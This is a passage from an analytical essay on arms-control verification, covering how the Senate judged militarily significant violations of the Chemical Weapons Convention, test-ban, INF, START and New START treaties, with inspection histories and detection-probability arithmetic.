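The critics were right that the tolerance shrinks, but it shrinks slowly as long as most of the defender's warheads are at sea. It shrinks quickly for a country that relies on silos or has so few submarines that only one is on patrol at a time. A percentage was not enough to show that 100 warheads had become dangerous under New START. The critics would have needed an exchange calculation for US forces at the new limits.

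### Chemical weapons: one ton or a thousand

Exchange calculations suit weapons whose main targets are other weapons of the same kind. Armies use chemical weapons against troops, ports and supply lines, and the United States had already decided to destroy its own. So when the Senate considered the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production, stockpiling and use of these weapons, it debated what weight of chemical agent would be militarily significant.

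Condition 33 of the draft resolution of April 1997 would have kept the United States out of the convention until the President could certify high confidence of detecting, within a year, the illicit production or storage of a single metric ton of chemical agent. Opponents called it a killer condition because no president could honestly make that certification.

The military's figures were much larger than one ton. A senator who wanted to strike the condition gave them in a floor speech that relied heavily on testimony by General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Congressional Record, April 23, 1997). The other figures in the table come from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994).

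| Amount of agent | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 1 ton | Could have real political impact, above all in a terrorist attack on unprotected people |
| Tens of tons a month | Used by Iran and Iraq against each other without changing the course of their war |
| 500 tons | What the United States first wanted to keep until every chemically armed country had joined |
| Several hundred to 1,000 tons | Needed to seriously disrupt US logistics in a war, according to Defense Department studies |
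| About 30,000 tons | US stockpile awaiting destruction |
| At least 40,000 tons | Former Soviet stockpile |

The one-ton figure is also odd because the convention lets each member keep up to one metric ton of the most dangerous agents for permitted purposes such as research on protection. Condition 33 would have required US intelligence to find a hidden stock no bigger than the one any member could hold openly.

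Shalikashvili would not offer a number of his own. He said the amount depended on the objective, the weather, the terrain, the agent and how well the target could defend itself, so "the quantity is totally scenario dependent". (Nuclear inspectors do use a fixed figure, the "significant quantity", roughly the material needed for one bomb.) He added that to use the agent as a weapon, a country also needs munitions to put it in, facilities to handle it and troops trained to use it. Each of these gives monitors another chance to notice a violation. Richard Perle, a prominent critic of the convention, agreed that possessing lethal chemicals did not by itself amount to a military capability.

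The critics had a better argument about time. In 1994 a general from the Joint Staff told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that some uses of chemical weapons would take thousands of tons and others only hundreds or less. The committee added that even slow covert production could build a militarily significant stockpile over several years. Most of the cheating scenarios it reviewed involved no more than 100 to 1,000 tons a year. A violator would need three to ten years to reach the range in the Defense Department studies at 100 tons a year, and at most one year at 1,000 tons a year.

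Monitors could not be relied on to notice in the meantime. The intelligence agencies had little confidence in their ability to monitor the hardest parts of the convention, and the factory declarations would be of limited help. Plants making under 30 tons a year of an organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine did not have to declare it, and for most other organic chemicals the cutoff was 200 tons a year for a whole site. In a study for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a contractor complained that these cutoffs were well above a militarily significant amount. The executive branch replied that anything small plants made in secret would be inconsequential, but the committee considered that judgment "open to debate".

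A useful threshold for chemical weapons would therefore have combined an amount with a period, such as 500 tons accumulated over five years. Condition 33 sensibly included a period, but paired it with an amount that hardly anyone with military responsibility thought would affect a war.

Both sides claimed the same standard. During the Senate's first attempt to take up the convention, one supporter gave a version of Nitze's test in the Congressional Record (1996), but warned colleagues that this field offered fewer certainties, because satellites can count silos and submarines but not chemical stocks. The following year, a senator who favored the strict conditions said he wanted high confidence of detecting significant violations. He called this the traditional standard and said he had voted for START II because the treaty met it. The two sides disagreed about how many tons would be significant,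 and the standard did not specify an amount.

Three former Republican defense secretaries, Donald Rumsfeld, James Schlesinger and Caspar Weinberger, testified against the convention. Rumsfeld said he would have supported a verifiable, global one, according to the Acronym Institute. The Senate struck condition 33 and approved the convention on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

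### Nuclear tests: how small an explosion matters

For nuclear tests, the natural measure is explosive yield, in tons or kilotons of TNT. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, but even this simple limit was hard to check. Analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, which traveled better through the rock under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk than through the rock in Nevada. A Soviet explosion therefore looked bigger than an American one of the same yield, and analysts had to correct for the difference.

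By Hafemeister's account, US agencies split three to three in 1987 on whether Moscow had probably broken the limit. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA thought it had not. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought it had. President Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviets with a "likely" violation. The correction was much too small, and President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, after American instruments had measured a test at Semipalatinsk. The apparent violation came from a measurement error, so its size was not evidence about Soviet weapons.

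The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 went further and banned every nuclear explosion, however small. This made the legal limit clear but guaranteed that some violations would be too small to detect. Spring (1999), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a Heritage Foundation paper published just before the Senate vote, made this central to his case that the treaty could not be verified. He noted that earlier administrations had sought a treaty that allowed explosions below some threshold because nobody could verify a ban on the smallest ones. He also cited press reports that US intelligence could not determine whether Russia had carried out a secret test on September 8, 1999. He worried most that the treaty's elaborate monitoring network would mislead officials into taking the lack of evidence for a test as evidence that nobody had tested. The Senate rejected the treaty that October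 by 51 votes to 48.

Spring showed that small tests could escape detection, but the effective verification standard also depends on what a country could gain from them. A National Academy of Sciences panel took up that question in 2002. It considered the main method of evasion, decoupling, in which the bomb is set off in a large underground cavity. Under ideal conditions, decoupling can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, so a 1-kiloton test would look like one of about 14 tons. The panel concluded that even with evasion methods, nobody could be confident of hiding a test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons. In 2012 a second Academies panel judged that Russia and China would probably need several multi-kiloton tests before they could trust new strategic weapons that went beyond their past experience, and that monitors would probably detect tests of that size.

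These findings meet the condition on which Harold Brown's double bind depended, because the smallest test that monitors would probably catch is smaller than the tests that would matter most. The argument is weakest for tests below 1 kiloton. Critics say an experienced nuclear power could use such tests to learn something useful about the safety or reliability of its weapons, or about very low-yield weapons, while the United States denied itself the same knowledge. Weapons designers are best placed to judge how much it could learn, and the most relevant evidence is classified.

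The dispute became more concrete in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted secret nuclear explosive tests, including one on June 22, 2020. He said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had used decoupling to hide them. China rejected the accusation. The organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network said that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. The two statements can both be true, because a muffled explosion of a few hundred tons falls in the range that the 2002 panel thought an evader might hide. Neither country has ratified the treaty, which has never entered into force, so they have no agreed procedure, such as an on-site inspection, for settling the matter.

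If the charge is correct, the tests were far smaller than those the Academies considered necessary for new strategic designs. The US government still treated them as serious, and many people would agree that a secret program of banned tests is serious at any yield.

### The case against a threshold

A threshold gives the other side an incentive to keep each violation just below it. In 1978 the Heritage Foundation warned of incremental violations that could together alter the military balance, and the chemical weapons figures show how this could happen. In the invented example, one hidden missile with ten warheads would be harmless, but twenty such missiles would supply the 200 extra warheads. Applying the threshold to the running total works only if monitors catch enough of the small violations to estimate that total, and a test limited to large violations gives them no reason to look for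 small ones.

In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker addressed this problem by adding to the standard. He repeated Nitze's definition to the Senate and then said that monitoring should also detect "patterns of marginal violations that do not present immediate risk to U.S. security". Detecting a pattern can be much harder than detecting a single violation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state commits 20 small violations and monitors have a 10 percent chance of catching each. They have an 88 percent chance of catching at least one, but only a 32 percent chance of catching three or more, which is about the fewest anyone would call a pattern. Baker did not say how many violations would make a pattern or how likely monitors had to be to find one, so a senator could use his criterion to pass or fail almost any treaty.

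Small violations can also reveal intent. The INF Treaty is a good test of this argument because its record includes both careless violations and worse ones. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads, more than three times the 856 warheads that the United States removed. Over the same period, the United States recorded six violations. For instance, Soviet crews moved missiles on their launchers when the treaty did not allow it, and parked some SS-20s just outside the site where they were due to be destroyed. For ten days in 1990, Soviet officials would not let inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister attributed the violations mostly to sloppiness and disagreements about procedure, and the two sides resolved them.

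The seventh case was harder to excuse. In 1990 the United States learned that 72 SS-23 missiles, a type that the treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate, were in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Moscow said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. They amounted to only about 4 percent of the number it had destroyed, too few to matter much by size alone. The United States still found that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty. But the evidence about Soviet intent was ambiguous, because American negotiators had never asked about missiles shared with allies. According to Hafemeister, this was partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles that West Germany owned.

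A small breach can also matter politically, as Shalikashvili accepted when he said that one ton of chemical agent might have a real political impact. But a government can rarely know beforehand which small breaches will become scandals, so it cannot design monitoring around political impact as it can around a figure such as 200 warheads or 500 tons.

Defenders of the size test reply that a demand to catch everything would rule out every treaty. The senator who attacked condition 33 said that no treaty is perfectly verifiable, and that without the convention a country making chemical weapons would not be violating anything. On the day of the vote, a supporter also said that the convention was imperfect, like all treaties, and asked whether Americans would be less likely to face chemical weapons with it than without it. In *New START Ratification*, Kristensen reports that the arms control expert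 Morton Halperin said in a 2010 debate that the question could not be whether the United States was completely sure of detecting the first instance of Russian cheating.

This reply works against condition 33, which did demand the impossible, but it works less well against critics who ask for less than perfection. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty*, for example, argues that a judgment of effectiveness should also consider the other side's compliance history, the risks of a violation and the difficulty of denying the violator its benefit. A government can accept all of that and still use a size threshold. It would need a lower threshold for a partner that has cheated before, since that partner is more likely to commit violations below the threshold, and a lower one still if the government would be slow to respond.

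Small violations are also useful because they show negotiators which rules are unclear. Hafemeister thinks the procedural quarrels over the INF Treaty are one reason the START Treaty grew to 280 pages. Clearer rules make it harder to pass off a deliberate breach as a misunderstanding, and they make monitoring easier to plan.

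## Estimating what monitoring would miss: the INF Treaty and START

A threshold such as 200 warheads is useful only if an assessor can also estimate how many warheads the other side could hide. Nobody can count hidden weapons, so analysts compare what the treaty partner declares with what US intelligence agencies estimate it has, based on satellite photographs, intercepted signals and what they know about the factories. When the estimate is higher than the declaration, analysts treat the difference as a possible hidden stock.

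That difference is much less certain than either number used to calculate it. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts think a factory built 1,000 missiles, give or take 10 percent, and that they watched 100 of them fly in tests. About 900 should remain, but the true number could be anywhere from 800 to 1,000. If the other side declares 850, the best guess is that it has hidden 50, but it could have hidden none or as many as 150. A 10 percent uncertainty in the production estimate becomes a 200 percent uncertainty in the estimate of the hidden stock. The assessor can still use the result by comparing the upper end of the range with the threshold. If 150 extra missiles would not change the military balance, the assessor can accept the gap without knowing the true figure.

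Analysts rate how well they can monitor each limit in a treaty separately. A single rating for the whole treaty would be misleading, because a government that wanted to cheat would pick the limit that was hardest to check. The United States could account for every Soviet missile silo and still miss a missile on a truck in a shed.

### How many SS-20s the Soviet Union had

The SS-20 missile led to the INF Treaty. It alarmed Western Europe because it carried up to three warheads and because its solid fuel and mobile launcher made it quicker to fire and harder to track than the missiles it replaced (Anderson and Nelson, *The INF Treaty*, 2019).

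The same features made it hard to count. As Dewey explained in August 1987, US satellites counted the missiles' canisters and the garages that housed them, which had sliding roofs for launching, but could not count the missiles themselves. Each launcher could also have spare missiles, and estimates ranged from one to five reloads per launcher. The United States then estimated that there were about 440 launchers, so the Soviet Union could have had from 880 to 2,640 SS-20s.

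Moscow declared about 650 SS-20 missiles. In January 1988 Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who led the opposition to the treaty, told the Foreign Relations Committee that classified data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) pointed to as many as 300 more. According to Belcher, Helms asked why the DIA was sticking to its estimate when the CIA and the State Department accepted the Soviet figure, and suggested that somebody had "cooked" the books. Paul Nitze agreed that the agencies' estimates varied but said the Soviet data mostly fell within their range. The public still cannot check who had the better case, because the released copy of the CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), a briefing file for the agency's director, is missing several pages and does not give the estimate.

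If the DIA's upper figure was right, the hidden missiles could have carried 900 warheads, slightly more than the 856 the United States gave up under the treaty. But the Soviet Union also had about 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. Nitze acknowledged that the treaty did not stop Moscow from aiming long-range missiles at the same European targets, although he thought this would waste expensive weapons. A hidden SS-20 force would therefore have added to a threat Western Europe already faced. It would still have been a large violation, and the Senate had good reason to look into it.

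To assess how well the INF Treaty could be monitored, members and staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee held 15 closed hearings and reviewed more than 250 intelligence documents, according to the committee's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence, United States Senate* (1989). Defense Department witnesses discussed what levels of cheating they considered militarily significant. The committee's classified report was 350 pages long, and its public report, *The INF Treaty Monitoring and Verification Capabilities* (1988), was nine pages.

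### Why a total ban is easier to check

Dewey gave an example of how an undercount can undermine a partial cut. If the West believed that Moscow had 440 launchers when it had 800, a 50 percent cut would leave 400, though the West expected 220. A ban avoids this problem because the permitted number is zero whatever the starting number was.

Under a ban, a single sighting is also enough to prove a violation, so a cheater has to keep every missile hidden all the time. Under a limit of 220 launchers, analysts have to count all the launchers at about the same time to find an excess. Suppose that the Soviet Union had hidden 300 banned missiles and that each had a 1 percent chance of being spotted in a given year. The chance that the United States would spot at least one that year is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, which would be wrong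 if all 300 were in the same tunnel.

Gottemoeller (2007), in *Looking Back*, likewise says that the global ban made the INF Treaty easier to verify. Some sightings were still unclear, however, because the Soviet Union could keep its SS-25, a long-range missile whose bases and launchers closely resembled those of the SS-20. It had also turned some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases.

The ban also covered flight tests, and Nitze's argument that hidden missiles would become unreliable depended on this. Without tests, Soviet commanders could not know whether aging motors or electronics still worked. A senator who opposed the treaty quoted a more detailed version on the Senate floor (Congressional Record, *Messages from the President*, 1988). According to this passage, hidden missiles would begin to deteriorate immediately, degrade seriously in the first three years and lose all their usefulness within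 a decade. The senator found this "amazing" and took it as an admission that nobody knew how many SS-20s there were and as a justification for ten years of American vulnerability.

He was right about the early years, when a hidden missile would be nearly as good as new. The claim that it would become useless also went too far, since an untested missile may still work. Doubts about reliability would matter most to a planner who needed hundreds of missiles to hit particular military targets on schedule, and much less to a government that only wanted to threaten a few cities. Nitze's more modest claim that the missile's usefulness would decline steadily is easier to defend.

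### Counting, destroying and watching the factory gate

Inspections under the INF Treaty began with a count to check each side's list of its missiles, launchers and sites. In an account published by the National Academies Press, the US On-Site Inspection Agency describes visiting 133 Soviet facilities within 60 days in July and August 1988. Doing this quickly made it harder to move missiles between sites to confuse the count.

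The inspectors could visit only declared sites, so the count could not reveal a missile that Moscow had left off the list. But it fixed the official number, so if a missile turned up elsewhere later, the Soviet Union could hardly blame a disagreement about the total. A cheater would also have to store and maintain its hidden missiles away from the equipment and trained crews at its normal bases.

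Inspectors then watched the destruction of each declared missile and signed a report once satisfied that the crews had followed the agreed steps. They made a closeout inspection when a base or other site stopped its missile work. By the end of 1988, American and Soviet teams had together carried out more than 200 inspections of all kinds, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

After that, each side could make a limited number of short-notice visits to check that banned missiles had not returned. Stars and Stripes (1988) reported a schedule of 20 visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185 over 13 years. The decline makes sense if hidden missiles did lose their value over time, but it also meant that the checks would be weakest when memories of the treaty's purpose had faded.

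American inspectors kept a permanent watch for new missiles at the Votkinsk factory. The factory had made the SS-20 and now assembled the SS-25, which had a similar first stage, so a closed canister leaving the plant could in principle contain either. The inspectors stayed outside the gate around the clock, measured what came out and could X-ray the canisters.

Before the treaty was finished, Dewey objected that inspecting a known plant would help little if the Soviets had a secret one elsewhere. This was a real limitation, but a secret factory would have been much harder to hide than a secret missile because it would have needed rocket motors, skilled workers and regular shipments for years. Monitoring at Votkinsk meant that the Soviet Union would have had to risk running such a factory to build new SS-20s.

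### The Senate debate

Helms called the treaty "an engraved invitation to cheat", according to *Ratifications of I.N.F. pact begin* in Papers Past. *Trust But Verify*, an article in the magazine Reason, argued that verification would not protect Americans if they did not know how many weapons to look for or where.

Secretary of State George Shultz told the Foreign Relations Committee that no treaty "can fully guarantee compliance with its terms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Paper Fuels Debate on Arms Pact*. He said that if the United States saw something suspicious, it would immediately call a meeting of the treaty's joint commission. A promise to raise the matter is a much weaker commitment than a promise to deny the Soviets the benefit of a violation.

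Bernard Rogers, who had recently retired as NATO's commander in Europe, opposed the treaty because he thought NATO needed its Pershing II missiles, which could reach Soviet territory within 13 minutes. By his reasoning, the treaty would have weakened deterrence even if both sides had obeyed it completely.

The most serious delay came from senators who were not trying to defeat the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *INF Treaty in Trouble* reported that in May 1988 David Boren, the Democratic chairman of the Intelligence Committee, and William Cohen, its senior Republican, wanted to postpone the floor debate because of a dispute with Moscow over on-site inspection. The committee wanted assurance that inspectors at Votkinsk could look at the SS-25s leaving the factory. Without that right, the Soviets could have shipped SS-20s under another name. Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze,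 settled nine technical points about inspection. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later said that senators and officials had drafted the US negotiating statement together.

The committee won two other concessions. The administration had the treaty's language clarified to specify which types of missile the ban covered, and it agreed to pay for better intelligence collection. These changes did more for verification than the amendments Helms proposed.

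One Helms amendment would have delayed the treaty until the President certified that the Soviet figures for the SS-20 were accurate. No president could honestly have done so while the agencies' estimates differed by hundreds of missiles. The Senate set the amendment aside by 81 votes to 13 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 572*, 1988). Another amendment would have allowed a side to withdraw if the other had supplied false or misleading information. The Senate rejected it by 89 to 9 (Voteview, 1988). The treaty already allowed withdrawal on six months' notice if a party decided that its supreme interests were in danger.

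A formal amendment would also have needed Soviet agreement. *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty* (Ericson 1988), written for the Heritage Foundation, explains that amendments and reservations change the two countries' obligations to each other, while understandings and declarations mostly bind or advise the President. Senators chose to constrain the President. Their main condition required the United States to interpret the treaty as the President and the Senate had both understood it when the Senate gave its consent. The condition grew out of an earlier dispute over the Reagan administration's attempt to reinterpret the ABM Treaty and did not concern the number of SS-20s. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*).

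### What the inspectors found

By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed all the missiles it had declared. Hafemeister gives the totals, which can be used to check some of the earlier estimates. Most of the estimates in the table come from figures printed in the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* when the treaty was signed. The SS-20 estimates come from Dewey and from Helms's account of the DIA's data.

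| Missile | Estimate before the treaty took effect | Destroyed by May 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | 880 to 2,640, from about 440 launchers with one to five reloads each; up to 950 in the DIA's data | 654 missiles, 509 launchers |
| SS-4 | 112 | 149 missiles, 72 launchers |
| SS-12 | 110 to 120 | 718 missiles, 132 launchers |
| SS-23 | 20 | 239 missiles, 106 launchers |

If the Soviet declaration was honest, the DIA's upper figure for the SS-20 was about 45 percent too high, and even the lowest estimate of reloads was too high. The Soviet Union would have had about 1.3 missiles per launcher, so most launchers would have had no reload. The figure of 440 launchers was too low, perhaps because it covered only those deployed at bases.

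The newspaper's figures were too low for the other missiles. Its SS-12 figure is close to the number of launchers, so it may have left out missiles in storage. Missing stored missiles cannot explain the SS-23 figure, because the newspaper listed 20 missiles and the Soviets destroyed five times that many launchers. The 239 also excluded the SS-23s that later turned up in Eastern Europe. In his statement *The SS-23 Issue*, Congressman Hyde (1990) called US information on Soviet production of the missile "clearly deficient".

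In 1979 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said that US monitoring had sometimes underestimated and sometimes overestimated how fast the Soviets were deploying strategic weapons. An assessor who assumes that intelligence always misses weapons will therefore infer hidden stocks that do not exist, but one who assumes that a low estimate is safe can be surprised, as Washington was by the SS-23.

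The destruction totals do not by themselves prove that the declaration was complete, because inspectors watched the Soviets destroy only what they had declared. Later history is better evidence, since no hidden SS-20 force came to light publicly after the Soviet Union broke up, when its military secrets became much easier to learn. The violation that brought down the treaty involved a new Russian cruise missile, which Moscow developed and tested after the 13 years of inspections had ended.

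### START: strong and weak limits

START was harder to monitor than the INF Treaty because it left thousands of weapons in place. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 1992 that US intelligence could monitor most of the treaty well, but its ratings varied widely from limit to limit.

| What the United States had to monitor | Confidence in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Deployed missiles in silos and on submarines; number of heavy bombers | Virtual certainty, if current practices continued |
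| Deployed mobile missiles | Adequate |
| Warheads credited to each type of missile | High |
| Destruction or conversion of missiles, launchers and bombers | High |
| Warheads actually on a particular missile | Unreliable without inspections |
| Mobile missiles in storage | Questionable |
| Range, arming and number of air-launched cruise missiles | Relatively low |

The condition in the first row matters because the rating could have fallen without a clear violation if Russia had begun to cover more of its weapons. START banned concealment but made exceptions for shelters that protected weapons from the weather and for concealment practices at missile bases, and it did not define "concealment measures" or "concealment practices".

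START's counting rules generally credited each type of missile with a set number of warheads, which could differ from the number a missile actually carried. Telemetry from flight tests showed how many warheads a missile could release, so analysts could be confident of the credited number, but they could not see how many were inside the nose cone of a missile on a submarine. In 1990, Moscow said that all its deployed SS-N-18 submarine missiles carried only three warheads each, and the Director of Central Intelligence acknowledged that his agencies could not tell whether this was true. The treaty allowed ten warhead inspections a year, and the committee expected them to show over time whether the Russians were illegally adding warheads to missiles in silos.

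Mobile missiles in storage worried the committee more. START permitted each side 250 of them, but the Director could "neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet figures for the total stock of undeployed missiles. As an upper bound, he judged that the Soviets had not run a large program to hide "several hundred or more". A hidden stock of 100 would have been consistent with that judgment. Those missiles would have carried 100 warheads if they were all single-warhead SS-25s, but 1,000, or a sixth of the START limit, if they were all ten-warhead SS-24s. An upper bound on missiles is therefore useful only if it is broken down by missile type.

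American negotiators had proposed narrowing this gap by placing permanent monitors at the plants that made solid-fuel rocket motors, as well as at the factories that assembled the missiles. Every solid-fuel missile needs motors, so counting the motors would have limited how many missiles a secret assembly plant could produce. The Soviets resisted, and the United States gave up the demand in return for concessions on its B-1 and B-2 bombers. The chief US negotiator told the committee that the final treaty gave less confidence that nobody was making or storing extra mobile missiles at undeclared sites.

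The gaps for cruise missiles were largely the United States' choice. It led in this technology and did not want Russian inspectors examining its bombers closely. The Joint Staff argued that bombers and their cruise missiles were too slow for a surprise attack, so cheating with them carried little military risk. The treaty left out sea-launched cruise missiles, partly because the United States could not find a limit on them that it could verify.

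The Intelligence Committee did not challenge the administration's view that the treaty as a whole was effectively verifiable. The Joint Staff had repeatedly rated the military risk from monitoring gaps as low. The former Soviet Union was in no condition to run a large secret program, because its missile industry was now spread across new countries and its economy was collapsing. Officials also thought that the new Russian government had no motive to cheat. If the Soviet Union had still been united and aggressive, the committee wrote, the same monitoring limits and cheating scenarios "would prompt much more concern".

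The practical obstacles to cheating were a sound reason for confidence, since a secret missile program needs factories and money. Trust in Russian motives was a weaker reason, because the committee was deeply concerned that the Soviet biological weapons program might be continuing. That suggested the Russian military could also hide a START violation, perhaps from its own civilian leaders. START was meant to last 15 years, so a judgment that depended on Russia's weakness in 1992 would need repeating as Russia recovered.

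### START II: fewer weapons and a stated threshold

START II, signed in January 1993, would have cut each side to 3,500 deployed warheads and banned land-based missiles carrying more than one warhead. It never took effect, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995) contains a public estimate of how large a violation would have to be to matter militarily. Defense Secretary William Perry told the committee that cheating could become militarily significant only if it gave Russia extra warheads numbering "in the many hundreds".

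The committee preferred a lower threshold but did not give a number. It worried more about hidden missiles and bombers than about hidden warheads. It wrote that all violations were significant and that lower limits made even minor ones proportionately riskier. Unlike the Joint Chiefs in 1992, Perry had at least given analysts a figure to compare with the monitoring estimates.

The new ban made some cheating easier to detect. The SS-24 had been among the hardest deployed missiles to count because some traveled by rail. Under START II, one sighting of an SS-24 launcher anywhere except a space-launch site would have been clear evidence of a violation. The treaty also allowed Russia to convert 90 silos from the huge SS-18 missile to the single-warhead SS-25. To cheat, Russia would have had to undo or fake a conversion, keep a secret supply of SS-18s, move them to the silos and fuel them, all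 without being caught. But inspectors had no right to watch further work on the silos after the agreed conversion, so Russia might have adapted them for some other missile.

Other provisions made monitoring harder or breakout easier. Russia could keep 105 SS-19 missiles by reducing each from six warheads to one. It did not have to replace the platform that held the six, so it could fairly quickly put five warheads back on each missile, 525 in all. That was close to Perry's threshold, and the committee called it one of the treaty's most obvious opportunities for breakout. Bombers reassigned to non-nuclear missions had to be visibly different from nuclear ones, but the differences did not have to affect what the aircraft could carry.

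Mobile missiles remained the biggest concern. The committee expected the SS-25 to become the backbone of Russia's land-based force and still could not rule out undeclared missiles at unidentified sites. The evidence on Russia's stored missiles had barely improved since 1992. Douglas MacEachin, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, testified that he had seen "a steady erosion of trained analysts" working on Russian strategic forces since 1993. Confidence ratings depend on the analysts who study the evidence, so they can fall even if neither the treaty nor the other side changes.

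Perry thought cheating was improbable because the two countries had become so open with each other, and he had personally examined Russian missiles and their control centers. General Shalikashvili doubted that Russia would gain enough from cheating to justify the risk. The committee did not consider these assurances sufficient and also relied on the upload hedge, the spare US warheads that crews could quickly add to missiles and bombers already in service. It judged that uploading the Trident II submarine missile and returning the B-1B bomber to a nuclear role would protect the United States for the time being against a breakout of as many as 2,500 Russian warheads.

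## Weighing warning time against response: the New START debate

Under START II, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee could not rule out hidden Russian missiles, so it counted on the upload hedge to offset them. New START raised the same problem in 2010, with lower limits and fewer inspections. The committee addressed it that October in a report that is the fullest public application of the effective verification standard. It relied heavily on a letter from Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who compared what Russia might gain by cheating with what the United States could do in response.

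START had expired on December 5, 2009, and its inspections and data exchanges had ended with it. The committee therefore described the choice as New START's monitoring or none at all. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, testified that without a treaty the Pentagon would have to guess at Russia's forces and might build too few weapons or too many. Five Republicans on the committee, in minority views printed with the report, blamed the administration for leaving only these options. START allowed a five-year extension, but the administration had not used it and had shown no interest in a bill by Richard Lugar, the committee's senior Republican, to keep the inspections going.

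Chilton's comparison is a good reason to ratify a treaty, but it does not show that the treaty is effectively verifiable, since almost any monitoring is better than none. The committee still had to work out which violations could be detected under the new rules, and what would happen if some went undetected.

### What the treaty let inspectors see

New START required a database of each side's missiles and heavy bombers within 45 days of taking effect. It listed each weapon's location and unique identifier, in effect a serial number. The two governments had to update the whole database every six months and report most changes within five days. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory, so that US satellites could watch for it.

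Of the 18 inspections allowed each year, ten were at missile and bomber bases, where inspectors counted warheads. The other eight were at places where Russia kept undeployed weapons or had converted or destroyed old ones.

START had allowed 28 visits a year. Dianne Feinstein, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued in her speech *New START Treaty* (2010) that the cut did little harm, because Russia had half as many sites as in 1991 and the new base visits combined two formerly separate inspections. According to the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4833* (2010), John Kerry, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, told the Senate that START had covered 70 sites in four countries, while New START covered 35, all in Russia. On those figures, the quota rose from 0.40 visits per site each year to 0.51. Critics instead counted the roughly 600 inspections that the United States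 had carried out in 15 years under START, which came to 40 a year, or 0.57 per site. By either measure, inspectors could visit an average site about once every two years, so the number of visits was not the main thing the United States gave up.

The loss of the permanent watch at the Votkinsk missile factory and of most telemetry was more serious. START had limited mobile missiles separately, so inspectors needed a count of new ones, but New START had no such limit. Russia had said years earlier that it would oppose keeping the watch because Russians had no similar factory to monitor in the United States, and the Bush administration had not insisted on it. Telemetry had supported START's counting rules, but New START counted the warheads on board. The two sides could exchange telemetry on up to five tests a year if both agreed. The Pentagon did not want a broader exchange, which might have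 covered its missile defense tests.

These reasons are sound as far as New START's own limits go. But the factory watch and the telemetry had also shown how many missiles Russia was building and how many warheads each could carry, which an assessor needs to judge the risk of breakout. John McCain, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, accepted that the treaty's terms might not require so much data, but he still expected the United States to become much less able to assess Russia's future missiles. The minority senators noted Gates's testimony that the ability to monitor the treaty would decline over time. The committee conceded that it would still be hard to know for certain how many deployed warheads or undeployed mobile missiles Russia had.

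### What ten warhead counts a year could find

Senators argued most about the warhead counts. Suppose that a share *s* of Russia's missiles secretly carry extra warheads and that inspectors pick missiles at random. Each count misses the cheating with probability 1 − *s*, so the chance that *n* counts find at least one overloaded missile is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

The table applies this formula to an invented force of 400 missiles, with four extra warheads on each overloaded one.

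| Share of missiles overloaded | Number of missiles | Extra warheads | Chance of at least one find in a year (10 counts) | Chance in three years (30 counts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 80 | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 40 | 160 | 65% | 96% |
| 20% | 80 | 320 | 89% | over 99% |
| 30% | 120 | 480 | 97% | over 99% |

The counts would probably expose 480 extra warheads within a year, so they work well by William Perry's threshold of many hundreds. They work less well for the Heritage working group's example of 100 warheads hidden on 25 missiles, which ten counts would have only a 48 percent chance of exposing.

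In another floor speech, *New START Treaty* (2010), Christopher Bond, the Intelligence Committee's Republican vice chairman, objected that ten inspections sampled only 2 to 3 percent of Russia's force. *Responding to Senator Bond on New START*, from the Federation of American Scientists, used the same arithmetic to show that this percentage hardly matters, because ten random counts reveal nearly as much about 4,000 missiles as about 400. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on several assumptions that a cheater would try to undermine.

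The 65 percent success rate assumes that all ten visits go to missile bases and that overloaded missiles are as likely as any others to be there. Russia could instead put the extra warheads on submarines at sea or on mobile missiles out on patrol. If half of the 40 overloaded missiles were always away and the rest of the force stayed at its bases, ten counts would succeed 42 percent of the time. The committee thought Russia could not keep this up, because equipment needs regular maintenance. After a few visits, inspectors could also tell from the identifiers which launchers were always missing.

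The cheating must also last long enough for inspectors to come across it. Ten visits a year is about one every five weeks, so Russia could load extra warheads between visits, leaving only satellites to give warning. The Federation expected satellites to spot a rapid loading, while Bond pointed out that satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. Both could be right, since a satellite might show unusual activity at many silos without showing what the crews had installed.

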